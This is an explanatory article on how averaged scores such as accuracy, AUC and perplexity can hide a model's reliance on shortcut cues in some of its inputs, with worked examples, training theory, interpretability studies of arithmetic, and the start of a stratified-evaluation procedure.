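# How average scores hide a model's reliance on shortcuts in part of its inputs

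## What an average score can hide

A training program adjusts a machine-learning model's internal numbers until the model's answers match the ones people have attached to a large collection of example inputs. Developers then test the model on new inputs, called the test set, and usually publish one number for the whole set. This number may be accuracy, which is the percentage of right answers, or it may be AUC or perplexity, which are explained later. A number calculated over all the test inputs together is called an *aggregate metric*.

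An aggregate metric depends on a model's answers, not on how the model reached them. Developers usually want the model to use an *intended mechanism*, a way of getting from input to answer that should keep working when conditions change. For a photograph of a cow, the intended mechanism is to go by the animal. But most photographed cows stand on grass, so grass is correlated with the label "cow" even though it isn't what makes the label correct. Such a feature is a *cue* (many papers say "spurious correlate"), and a model takes a *shortcut* when it answers by the cue instead of the intended mechanism.

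*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) popularised the term "shortcut". It brought together failures that separate fields had called dataset bias, covariate shift or the Clever Hans effect, and defined shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. One example is a pneumonia detector that worked on X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance by a metal token on the scan, and used the pneumonia rate there to help make its predictions.

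Geirhos and colleagues trained a simple network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but did no better than guessing once the researchers broke the link between position and shape, because it had learned to classify by position. At least three rules fit the original pictures: shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Tests on pictures with the same arrangement can't distinguish between these rules. Geirhos and colleagues concede that which rule counts as the intended one depends on the observer.

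The star-and-moon network differs in two ways from the models that cause the most trouble in practice. It used one rule for every picture, whereas those models may work as intended on most inputs and follow a cue on the rest. Its original test set also had no star in a moon's corner, so no breakdown of the results could have exposed the shortcut. In most real data the cue is occasionally wrong, so the test set already contains evidence of the shortcut, but only a little.

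### Two models with the same score

In this hypothetical example, a test has 1,000 inputs, and the right answer to each is yes or no. Each input also contains a cue that points to one of the two answers. An input is *cue-agreeing* if its cue points to the right answer and *cue-conflicting* if it points to the wrong one.

Model 1 uses the intended mechanism on 700 of the inputs and gets 95% of them right, regardless of the cue. On the other 300, it gives whichever answer the cue points to. A *regime* is a set of inputs on which a model uses the same mechanism, so model 1 has two regimes, A with 700 inputs and B with 300. In each regime, the cue points to the right answer on 90% of the inputs.

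Model 2 uses the intended mechanism everywhere. It is right on 95% of the inputs in A and on 90% of those in B, which are a little harder. (For model 2 the letters A and B merely name two sets of inputs, since its mechanism is the same in both.)

| Inputs | Number | Model 1 right | Model 2 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, cue-agreeing | 630 | 598.5 | 598.5 |
| A, cue-conflicting | 70 | 66.5 | 66.5 |
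| B, cue-agreeing | 270 | 270 | 243 |
| B, cue-conflicting | 30 | 0 | 27 |
| All | 1,000 | 935 | 935 |

Some counts include halves because they are expected values. Both models score 93.5% overall, with 95% in regime A and 90% in regime B, so scoring the 300 inputs in B separately would still show no difference. Within B, because of the shortcut, model 1 gets 27 more right answers than model 2 on the 270 inputs where the cue agrees, and 27 fewer on the 30 where it conflicts. Only the 30 conflicting inputs expose the failure, because model 1's lead on the others wouldn't look like a defect. A gap of 27 right answers out of 30 is far too large to be chance, but a smaller gap on so few inputs would call for confidence intervals.

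The general rule behind the table is that overall accuracy is the sum, over all cells, of each cell's share of the inputs multiplied by the accuracy in that cell. With r for the regime and c for the cue's state (agreeing or conflicting):

overall accuracy = Σ p(r, c) × a(r, c)

where p(r, c) is the share and a(r, c) the accuracy. For model 1 this gives 0.63 × 0.95 + 0.07 × 0.95 + 0.27 × 1 + 0.03 × 0 = 0.935. The cell that matters has a weight of 0.03. Whatever happens in it, from perfection to total failure, can move the overall score by three percentage points at most, and developers routinely see differences of that size between two versions of a model.

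An evaluator who knows the cue but doesn't know that regimes exist would naturally compare all cue-agreeing inputs with all cue-conflicting ones. Model 1 is right on 868.5 of the 900 cue-agreeing inputs (96.5%) and 66.5 of the 100 cue-conflicting ones (66.5%). Model 2 scores 93.5% on both. The 30-point drop reveals that model 1 depends on the cue, but it makes the dependence look mild and spread over the whole test.

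A third constructed model does have that mild dependence. Model 3 follows the cue on a random 30% of the inputs, in A and B alike, and uses the intended mechanism with 95% accuracy on the rest. It is right on 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.95 = 96.5% of cue-agreeing inputs and 0.70 × 0.95 = 66.5% of cue-conflicting inputs, exactly the same as model 1.

| Accuracy on | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
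| All inputs | 93.5% | 93.5% | 93.5% |
| Regime A | 95% | 95% | 93.5% |
| Regime B | 90% | 90% | 93.5% |
| Cue-agreeing inputs | 96.5% | 93.5% | 96.5% |
| Cue-conflicting inputs | 66.5% | 93.5% | 66.5% |
| Cue-conflicting inputs in B | 0% | 90% | 66.5% |
| All inputs, if the cue agrees on only 50% of B | 81.5% | 93.5% | 89.9% |
| All inputs, if the cue agrees on only 10% of B | 69.5% | 93.5% | 86.3% |

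Splitting the scores by regime alone does not distinguish model 1 from model 2, and splitting them by cue alone does not distinguish model 1 from model 3. The two sets of scores together distinguish all three models, but they don't show where model 1 goes wrong, because its figures would also fit a model that is right on 66.5% of the cue-conflicting inputs in each regime. An evaluator has to score each combination of regime and cue separately to see that model 1 fails on every cue-conflicting input in B and has no such trouble in A.

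*Reliance* is how much a model's answer depends on the cue, measured by how often the answer changes when only the cue changes. It is the right quantity to measure and is more direct than accuracy, but its average can mislead in the same way, so it also needs to be reported separately for each regime. Model 1 has a reliance of zero in A and 100% in B, while model 3 has a reliance of 30% in both. Both models average 30% over the test.

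A *group* is any subset of the test inputs that is scored separately, also called a stratum, subgroup or slice. *Worst-group accuracy* is a model's accuracy on the listed group where it does worst, so it depends on which groups are listed. In the example, models 1 and 2 both have a worst-group accuracy of 90% when the groups are A and B. When the groups are the four crossed cells, model 1 has 0% and model 2 still has 90%.

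Often nobody can list the right groups because nobody has labelled them. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) named this problem *hidden stratification* in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. It occurs when a labelled class contains unlabelled groups on which a model performs differently. For example, an X-ray model may recognise a collapsed lung far better when a chest drain is already in place.

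An input is *eligible* for a mechanism if that mechanism could produce the right answer on it, whether or not the model used it. The shortcut could answer all 900 cue-agreeing inputs, but model 1 uses it on only 270 of them. Model 2's results show that most of B is eligible for the intended mechanism, so the difficulty of these inputs did not force model 1 to rely on the cue. Finding out which mechanism a model used on an eligible input takes a separate test.

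### When conditions change

Although all three models score 93.5%, the mechanism matters when the cue's reliability changes, as the last two rows of the table show. Suppose that in B the cue agrees with the right answer on a share g of the inputs, instead of the original 0.9, and nothing else changes. Model 1's overall accuracy is then 0.665 + 0.3 × g. It scores 81.5% at g = 0.5, where the cue is worthless, and 69.5% at g = 0.1, where the cue usually points to the wrong answer. Model 2 stays at 93.5% throughout.

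Model 3 loses much less than model 1, although the two looked equal when the inputs were divided by cue. If the cue became unreliable in A but stayed reliable in B, model 3 would lose more. It would fall to 76.7% once the cue agreed with the label on only 10% of A, while model 1 would lose nothing. To forecast a model's loss, we therefore need to know in which regimes it relies on the cue, as well as how much.

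Shifting shares can also mislead through Simpson's paradox, in which an association in a whole population can vanish or reverse in every one of its parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) gives Simpson's figures, in which a treatment and a control both have a 50% success rate overall, but the treatment does better among men (about 61% against 57%) and among women (about 44% against 40%). The overall rates are equal because men recovered more often than women and made up a smaller share of the treated patients than of the control group.

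Such a reversal cannot occur when both scores use the same shares, as they do when two models are scored on the same test set. A model that is at least as accurate in every cell is then at least as accurate overall. A reversal can occur when the test set changes. Suppose model 2's accuracy falls from 95% to 94.5% in A and from 90% to 87% in B, but the new test set has 900 inputs from A and only 100 from B. The overall score rises from 93.5% to 93.75%.

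A related effect appears when researchers compare many models. They often plot each model's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on data from a new source, and the two usually rise together. Many have read this as a sign that harmful cues are rare in practice. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined subsets of the new-source data in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*. One experiment used 1,800 models that classify chest X-rays as having a finding or not. The training images came from four collections and the 71,433 test images from a fifth. Across all the test images, the correlation between familiar and new accuracy was 0.86. On a subset of 55,000 images, about three quarters of the total, it was −0.60, so models that were more accurate on familiar data tended to be less accurate on these images.

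The researchers had searched for a subset with exactly this property, which would make the result suspect without further checks. They chose the images with one set of models and confirmed the correlation with others. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation, and subsets of the images that models most often got wrong had a weak positive one, so difficulty alone does not explain the result. The negative correlation is consistent with a shortcut that helps on data like the training data and hurts on other data, but it does not identify the shortcut, so attributing the result to such cues remains an inference. The size of the subset varied widely between datasets. In PACS, a collection of object pictures in different artistic styles, the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation held only 6% of the images.

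### AUC

Many classifiers output a score, such as an estimated risk of disease, and the user chooses the threshold at which to act. Their accuracy depends on that threshold. AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) requires no threshold because it measures how well the scores rank the inputs. It equals the chance that a randomly drawn positive input, such as a patient with the disease, gets a higher score than a randomly drawn negative one. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

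AUC is an average over pairs, one positive and one negative in each, and it splits into groups neatly if only the positives are divided. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, state the rule:

pooled AUC = Σ (group's share of the positives) × (AUC of that group's positives against all the negatives)

In a constructed example, 90% of a detector's positives carry a cue. The detector ranks these with an AUC of 0.95 and the remaining 10% with an AUC of 0.60, so its pooled AUC is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.915. The pooled figure is respectable even though the detector does barely better than chance on positives without the cue.

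Kallus and Zhou's rule may not hold when the negatives are also divided into groups, because the pooled AUC also compares positives from one group with negatives from another. Sudjianto and Liu (2025), in *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics*, work through a case with six inputs. One group has two positives, with scores 0.9 and 0.8, and a negative with 0.4. The other has a positive with 0.6 and two negatives with 0.7 and 0.3. The model orders eight of the nine pairs correctly, so the pooled AUC is about 0.89. Only four of the pairs lie within a group, and the AUC is 1 inside the first group and 0.5 inside the second. Averaging these two figures, weighted by each group's number of inputs or pairs, gives only 0.75, because the average leaves out the five pairs that span both groups, all of which the model orders correctly. If both groups share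 the same three negatives, the rule works again. The AUCs are then 1 and 2/3, the groups' shares of the positives are 2/3 and 1/3, and the weighted sum is 8/9.

A problem can appear only in pairs that take the positive from one group and the negative from another. Kallus and Zhou fitted a risk model to COMPAS data, records of American defendants that include whether they reoffended. The model ranked people about equally well within each racial group, with an AUC of 0.737 for Black defendants and 0.701 for white defendants. But it ranked a Black person who did not reoffend as safer than a white person who did with probability 0.604, and a white person who did not reoffend as safer than a Black person who did with probability 0.813. An evaluator who computed only an AUC for each group would have found little wrong. Shortcut studies that compare positives with and without a cue should therefore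 use one common set of negatives or also report the crossed pairs.

### Perplexity

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the one that actually came. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, or, for a text of n tokens:

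perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log P(token i | the tokens before it) )

Lower is better. A perplexity of 10 corresponds roughly to the uncertainty of a choice between ten equally likely tokens.

Because the loss is an average over tokens, rare tokens have little effect on it. In a hypothetical example, a model with a loss of 1 on every token of a 1,000-token text has a perplexity of 2.72. If its loss on ten of those tokens rises to 3, the probability it gives to the right token falls from 37% to 5% in those ten places, but the average loss rises by only 0.02 and the perplexity to 2.77. If those ten tokens were the only ones that required the intended mechanism, the model would have lost most of its ability to predict such tokens, while the published perplexity would have risen by only 2%.

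*What Is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-Context Language Modeling?* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines why models with low perplexity on long documents are not particularly good at using them. For each token, it compares the log-probability a strong model assigns when given the whole preceding document with the one it assigns when given only a short stretch before the token. In a collection of government reports, the longer context made the log-probability much higher for fewer than 10% of the tokens. A model can predict most of the rest from the last few lines.

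Across nine models, ordinary perplexity correlated at only −0.18 with scores on a benchmark of long-document tasks. Perplexity averaged over only the key tokens correlated at −0.96 (negative because lower perplexity is better). Nine models is a small sample, and the method needs a capable second model to select the key tokens. When each model selected its own, the measure no longer distinguished good models from bad. Still, the difference between the two correlations came entirely from which tokens were averaged.

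*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem to this effect about Transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, that use a common kind of position encoding and are given the task of copying a string of zeros and ones. Suppose such a model copies every opening stretch of some infinite string correctly and with complete certainty. Then for every large enough length, there is another string of that length that the model copies wrongly. As the length grows, the logarithm of the model's perplexity on these strings approaches zero, the value for a perfect prediction.

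The simplest illustration compares a long row of zeros with the same row with a one at the end. For long inputs, the network's predictions on the two become nearly identical, so it gets the last digit wrong, but that one bad loss is negligible when divided by a very large n. The researchers saw the same trend in a small Transformer of their own and, with more noise, in Google's Gemma 3 4B.

Averaging is not the only difficulty they found. Perplexity also mixes up whether a model is right with how sure it is. In a simplified setting, where a model answers yes-or-no questions with the same confidence every time, the average loss is

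−a × log(confidence) − (1 − a) × log(1 − confidence)

where a is the accuracy. A model with 90% accuracy and 90% confidence has a loss of 0.325. A model with 93% accuracy and 99% confidence has a loss of 0.332, so someone who chose by perplexity would pick the less accurate one.

Perplexity is more informative when researchers examine it token by token. Prins, Punzo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?*, using pairs of sentences that differ in one or a few deciding words, such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself". They put each pair into a prompt twice, once with the sentences in the correct roles and once with the roles reversed, and counted a model as right if the correct prompt had the lower perplexity. Then they computed how much of the difference in perplexity came from the deciding words. They tested four open-weight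 models with 3 to 7 billion parameters and found no correlation between accuracy and the share of the difference that the deciding words explained. On pronoun agreement, accuracy was high, but the deciding words accounted for at most half of the difference.

The other half may not all come from shortcuts. Changing a word alters what a competent reader expects next, so some of the shift on later tokens is legitimate. Prins and colleagues also doubt that single words should decide the answer in the stereotype task. Their result is stronger as a warning about accuracy, because a right answer on such a pair is poor evidence that the model relied on the word that makes it right.

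### A high score on a reasoning test

On a real test, unlike in the constructed example, researchers have to find out which mechanisms a model uses. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, tried to do this for ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles in which the solver sees a few coloured grids before and after some transformation, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. Each puzzle is based on a simple idea such as "above and below". The researchers asked three reasoning models from 2025 (OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro) for the finished grid and for the rule in words. They then sorted the rules by hand into those that expressed the intended idea, those that fit the examples in some unintended way, and those that were wrong.

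o3 solved 75.6% of the puzzles when the grids were written out as numbers, slightly more than the 73% that human participants solved from pictures. But about 27% of its correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% for the humans. So o3 both found the correct grid and gave the rule the designers intended for at most about 55% of all the puzzles.

One puzzle asks for the colour in the middle. Claude's rule was to find the numbers that occur least often, sort them, and return the second smallest. This gives the right grid, so the score counts it as a success. But the rule is a shortcut because it depends on which number stands for which colour, and numbering the same colours differently could make it fail.

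An average score can also understate how often a model finds the intended rule. When given the puzzles as images, o3 produced the correct grid for only 29.2% of them, yet it stated the intended rule for 40.0%.

The reliability of the 27% figure depends on whether the rule a model states reflects what it did. Beger and colleagues found that the grid matched the stated rule in over 90% of the cases they examined, so the rule is reasonable evidence, though a model could still reach a grid one way and describe another. Sorting the rules also required judgement, and in a check on 192 rules, pairs of annotators agreed on 84.8% on average. The human figure is less certain, because about 19% of the rules that people gave with correct grids were missing or too unclear to sort. These uncertainties don't seem large enough to account for the whole gap between 7% and 27%.

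When each model was run three times on 48 of the puzzles, the totals barely changed, but the rule fell into the same category all three times for only 54 to 56% of the puzzles that could be compared. A model that draws its answers partly at random may use different mechanisms on the same input from run to run, so an evaluator who runs each input only once can assign it to the wrong regime.

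## How training produces different mechanisms for different inputs

Ordinary training can unintentionally produce a model that works as it should on some inputs and follows a cue on the rest, because training changes a model only while its answers on the training examples are wrong or uncertain. Once a cue has made most of those answers right, training does little to make the model learn anything else.

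### Gradient starvation

During training, a program measures the model's loss on each example. It then calculates the *gradient*, which is how much the loss would change with a small change in each of the model's weights (its internal numbers). The program moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Most classifiers, like language models, use a loss called cross-entropy. With this loss, a yes-or-no example contributes to the gradient in proportion to the probability the model gives to the wrong answer. An example the model gets right with 99% confidence contributes a fiftieth as much as one where it gives each answer 50%.

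When two features both predict the answer, the model may learn one of them faster. Once it can confidently answer examples using that feature, those examples add almost nothing to the gradient, so little gradient is left for learning the other feature, however informative it is. Researchers call this *gradient starvation*.

The 1,000 inputs from the earlier example can train a minimal model with two weights, one for the intended feature and one for the cue. Suppose the intended feature always points to the right answer but is clear in A (strength 1) and faint in B (strength 0.2). The cue has strength 1 everywhere and points to the wrong answer on 10% of the inputs. For each input, the model multiplies each feature's weight by its strength and adds the results, counting the cue as negative where it points to the wrong answer. If the sum is m, the model gives the wrong answer a probability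 of 1/(1 + e^m).

| Probability given to the wrong answer | Number of inputs | Both weights 0 | Only the cue learned | Intended weight 6, cue weight 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, cue-agreeing | 630 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.0006 |
| A, cue-conflicting | 70 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.011 |
| B, cue-agreeing | 270 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.063 |
| B, cue-conflicting | 30 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.57 |
| Gradient on the intended weight | | 380 | 137 | 8 |

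The gradient in the bottom row is the sum, over all inputs, of the intended feature's strength times the probability of the wrong answer. Learning the cue cuts it from 380 to 137, and half of what remains comes from the 100 cue-conflicting inputs. If the cue conflicted on only 1% of the inputs, the gradient would fall to 15.

In the last column, training has raised the intended weight to 6, and the cue weight that then fits best is about 1.5. On the clear inputs, the intended feature outweighs the cue by 6 to 1.5, so the model gets them all right. On the faint inputs, the intended feature contributes only 0.2 × 6 = 1.2, so the cue determines the output and the model gets all 30 cue-conflicting inputs wrong. The same two weights therefore produce a reliance of zero in A and 100% in B, with an overall accuracy of 97%. These errors would disappear if the intended weight rose above about 7, but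 its gradient is now about a fiftieth of what it was at the start. Stopping training early or adding weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, can leave the errors in place.

Pezeshki and colleagues, in *Gradient Starvation* (2020), derived the effect for a more general case. They assumed a yes-or-no task, weight decay of strength λ, and a network so wide that its outputs are nearly a linear function of its weights. At the point where training settles, the gradient of the loss and the pull of the weight decay cancel out, which gives

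θ = (1/λ) × Σ α_i × y_i × φ_i

Here θ is the list of all weights, y_i is the right answer to example i (+1 or −1), φ_i lists how the output on example i responds to each weight, and α_i is the probability of the wrong answer, as in the table. A standard matrix decomposition then splits the training data into features. Each feature j has a strength s_j and is present in example i to a degree u_ij. The network's response to feature j, meaning how much it has learned to use it, comes out as

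z_j = (s_j² / λ) × Σ u_ij × α_i

The strength of feature 1 can affect feature 2 only through the α_i, which all features share. If feature 1 gets stronger, the network classifies the examples that contain it more confidently, and their α_i shrink. Pezeshki and colleagues prove that when two features overlap slightly in the examples and feature 1 is the stronger, strengthening it further lowers the response to feature 2. The proof covers two features and relies on approximations, so it explains a tendency but can't predict what a particular network will learn.

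LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analysed a two-layer network without the linear approximation. In their task, the right answer depends on whether two input bits differ, while the cue is a single bit and therefore easier to learn. If cue-conflicting examples are rare enough, accuracy approaches 100% on cue-agreeing inputs and 0% on cue-conflicting ones, even with enough data to learn the intended rule if there were no cue. The theorem requires the conflicting share to shrink towards zero as the inputs get longer. In simulations with a larger share, the network learned both features in separate sets of neurons, and the cue feature never disappeared.

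They also calculated how fast the intended feature grows in an idealised single neuron once the network has learned the cue. If the cue conflicts with the intended feature in a share q of the examples, the rate is 2q(1 − q) × log((1 − q)/q). Reducing q from 10% to 1% slows growth by a factor of more than four.

### Experiments with cues in images

CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs in which few of the blond people are men. Blond men appear in 1,387 of about 162,000 training pictures, or 0.85%. Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network to tell blond from dark hair, and it reached 94.6% accuracy on average but only 40.4% on its worst group, blond men. When they added a penalty on very confident outputs, which counteracts starvation, worst-group accuracy rose to 83.2% and the average fell to 91.6%. So the training pictures contained enough information to do much better on blond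 men. The penalty had four settings to tune, so the size of the improvement is less certain than its direction.

Their other main experiment is weaker evidence. The task was to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, and the colour of the digit matched the label in 80 or 90% of the training images but in only 10% of the test images. Ordinary training gave 91.1% accuracy on the training images and 23.7% on the test images. But a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so shape could match at most 75% of them. This made colour the better predictor of the training labels, and training could have favoured it even without starvation.

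In the same experiment, the penalty raised test accuracy to 68.4%, but the network had still learned the colour rule. When the researchers showed it coloured images with no digit, it scored 9.4%, the same as the ordinary network, so it was nearly always following the colour. It had also learned to use shape, and its predictions usually followed shape when both were present.

Starvation favours whichever feature a network learns fastest, which is often the simplest one. This preference for simple features is called *simplicity bias*. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) tested it on constructed data with one simple feature and several complex ones. A feature counted as simpler if a classifier needed fewer straight pieces to separate the classes with it. Randomising the simple feature reduced the AUC to 0.5, the level of guessing, while randomising all the complex features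 left it at 1.0. The simple feature was sufficient for every example and the networks used it on all of them, so their mechanism did not differ between inputs. A network can use different mechanisms for different inputs only if it also learns something of the intended feature.

### Underspecification

In the digit experiment, the cue fitted the training labels better than the intended feature did. Often the two fit equally well, so training loss doesn't favor either. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many different models that do about equally well on new data like the training data.

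D'Amour and colleagues give the example of an epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days D that a patient stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so case counts determine only that difference. The growth rate is 0.2 a day both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 and when β = 0.7 and D = 2. Yet each early patient infects three other people with the first pair of values and 1.4 with the second. The researchers found pairs that fitted the early data identically but predicted peaks that differed by orders of magnitude.

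D'Amour and colleagues saw the same thing in real data. They built 1,000 models that predict eye pressure from genes, each using a different selection from clusters of nearly interchangeable genetic variants. The models all performed about equally well on British test subjects, but their performance varied much more on non-British ones, and the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.135. The researchers also trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed, which fixes the random choices made in training. Accuracy on the standard test was 75.9% ± 0.11. Across the case studies, models with such similar scores diverged on tests of specific weaknesses, and the researchers report that changing the seed alone can lead to a different shortcut.

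Underspecification differs from a structural failure, in which the cue improves the score on the training distribution. For example, doctors had drawn ink marks around suspicious skin lesions, so a model that ignored the ink would have lost useful information. An auditor can roughly tell the two apart by retraining the model with several seeds. A structural problem should recur in every run, while underspecification should produce runs that fail in different places. If the problem is underspecification, a clean audit of one trained model is weak evidence about the next one from the same procedure.

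When the training loss does not determine which features a model uses, the network's design and pretraining can. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) studied methods that train several models to fit the same data but make different predictions on other data, in the hope that one uses the intended feature. Replacing the best combination of network design and pretraining with the second best lowered accuracy by up to 20 percentage points.

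### Several mechanisms in one network

A large network can learn many mechanisms for the same task, and nothing in training requires it to keep only one. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe language models as a "motley mix" of circuits, which are groups of components that together perform a computation. Some circuits store memorised text, some follow shallow statistical patterns, and some carry out a general procedure. They run in parallel, and the output depends on their combined effect.

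In one experiment, researchers trained a small Transformer on addition that wraps around at 113, as hours do at 12. The network first memorised its training examples and later formed a circuit that computes the answer. By switching off each part in turn, the researchers could follow both mechanisms as they developed in the same network. Accuracy on the training examples did not reveal the change because it had reached 100% early on.

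In another case, a circuit for logical form processed syllogisms correctly, but circuits that respond to the plausibility of the content sometimes overrode it, and the models were less likely to accept valid arguments with absurd premises. In a third case, a network trained to make legal moves in the board game Othello tracked the state of the board for most of the game but seemed to rely less on that information in the last moves. The researchers suspect that simple rules are enough by then.

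Beckmann and Queloz synthesise other people's work, much of it on small networks. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested 12 open-weight models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on one task under 75 conditions. The models had to continue sequences whose visible symbols depended on a hidden, changing state. No single known algorithm matched the models' predictions in every condition, and the internal patterns that drove the predictions changed with the type of sequence.

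Simple mechanisms may also account for most of an average score. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) reports that three simple quantities explained up to 98% of the variance in the probabilities that language models gave to words: how common a word is, how often it follows the preceding few words, and how close its meaning is to that of the context. This is a statistical fit and doesn't prove that the models compute these quantities.

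### Arithmetic

The most detailed evidence comes from arithmetic. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four language models, mainly Llama3-8B, on problems such as "226 − 68 =". They replaced the activity of individual components with their activity on a different problem and measured how much the answer changed. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each layer of the later half of the network were enough to reproduce most of the model's behaviour.

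Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. One is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the probability of all the answers in that range. Others respond to an even first number or to a particular remainder. The researchers matched 91% of the important neurons to such a pattern. Each neuron raises the probability of many answers, but several neurons together raise the probability of the right one. The model therefore does arithmetic with what the researchers call a "bag of heuristics", and uses neither a general algorithm nor a memorised table.

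To test this, they switched off all the neurons of one type. Accuracy on the problems that matched the pattern fell by an average of 29 points from 95%, and it fell less on other problems. In Pythia-6.9B, a model with published snapshots from its training, the heuristics already accounted for most of the arithmetic performance at the earliest snapshot that was good at arithmetic. These heuristics mean that the model uses different sets of neurons for different problems, so its reliability can vary from one set of numbers to another. They are not shortcuts in the sense used here, because the range of a result does constrain the answer.

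Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested whether models use the same neurons when a problem appears in symbols, as a word problem or as Python code. In three Llama-3 models with about 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, they found a small set of neurons that mattered in all three formats. They then took problems that a model solved in one format but not in another and copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. In the largest model, this corrected over 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80 to 85% in multiplication. Copying the activity of the same number of random neurons corrected almost none.

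Naganna and colleagues conclude that the formats share one circuit, which is sometimes in the wrong state. That may go too far, because the copied neurons are in the layers where the answer forms, and copying them may have carried over a finished answer. The neurons' roles were also less stable than their location. Only 30.6% of the neurons fell into exactly the same families of heuristics in all three formats, although the families overlapped considerably.

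De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) found much less sharing when numbers were written as words. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, they gave 13 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters the same sums in digits and in three languages. For each language, they compared the 1% of units that most affected the model's answers with the top 1% for digits.

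| Format | Median accuracy | Overlap with the circuit for digits |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 |

The overlap is the number of shared units divided by the number in either circuit. The model almost always answered incorrectly when a problem written in words barely engaged the circuit for digits, and it was right more often, though not reliably, when the problem did engage that circuit.

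The two studies may be compatible. Naganna and colleagues picked their neurons from problems that the models had solved, whereas de Varda and colleagues also included problems that the models had failed, which were the majority when numbers were written as words. A model may use roughly the same neurons whenever it succeeds, whatever the format, and fail when the format doesn't activate them. Neither study establishes how many mechanisms a model has. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that a search for one circuit in mixed data can merge two distinct mechanisms without visible loss of fit, so counting mechanisms requires causal tests on separate sets of inputs.

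### Where to expect a split

Four conditions make a split likely, and they closely match the causes that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues give for hidden stratification. The evidence is stronger for some of these conditions than for others.

The best-supported explanation for why a model relies on a cue is that the cue is easy to detect. Both theory and experiments on constructed data support this. Which cues are easy for a large pretrained model is still a matter of judgement, because the definitions of simplicity that work for constructed data don't carry over to photographs or text.

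Theory and experiment also directly support a role for rarity. LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem depends on cue-conflicting examples being rare, and the blond men in CelebA show what can happen in practice when they are. But because those men are both rare and cue-conflicting, the CelebA experiment can't separate the effect of rarity from the effect of cue conflict. A low score on a group also doesn't prove that the model relies on a shortcut. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) found that performance gaps between groups can grow even with balanced data and no obvious shortcut, because one group is harder for the model to learn.

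The claim that a model's mechanism splits where the intended feature is faint is mostly an inference. It follows from the arithmetic of the two-weight model and is consistent with the syllogism results, but none of these experiments made the feature fainter in one part of the data and measured reliance there. If the feature is absent from that part, the model can do no better there than follow the cue, and longer training will not help.

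The effect of less accurate labels in one group is also an inference. Suppose 15% of the labels in B are wrong. The intended feature then matches only 85% of them, so a cue that matches 90% predicts the labels better. The digit experiment is consistent with this reasoning but doesn't test it, because its wrong labels were spread throughout the data rather than limited to one group. If the test labels contain the same errors, a model that follows the cue in B will also score higher on the test than one that uses the intended feature.

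## Measuring groups that can be named in advance

An evaluator who suspects that a model relies on a particular cue can label each test input for that cue and score the model separately on the resulting groups. Researchers call this *stratified* or *disaggregated* evaluation. It requires no access to the model's internals. It would have distinguished the three constructed models described earlier if the evaluator had thought of both the cue and the regimes.

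### The procedure

1. Choose the attributes. These should include the suspected cue, such as the background of a photograph, and anything that might separate one regime from another, such as image quality.
2. Cross the attributes with the right answer. Two backgrounds and two kinds of bird make four groups. Without this step, the group "water background" would contain both waterbirds (cue-agreeing) and landbirds (cue-conflicting), and the shortcut's gains on one could cancel its losses on the other.
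3. Fix a minimum group size before looking at any scores, so that the scores can't influence which groups count.
4. Score each group on inputs that the model did not see in training.
5. Give an interval for each score.

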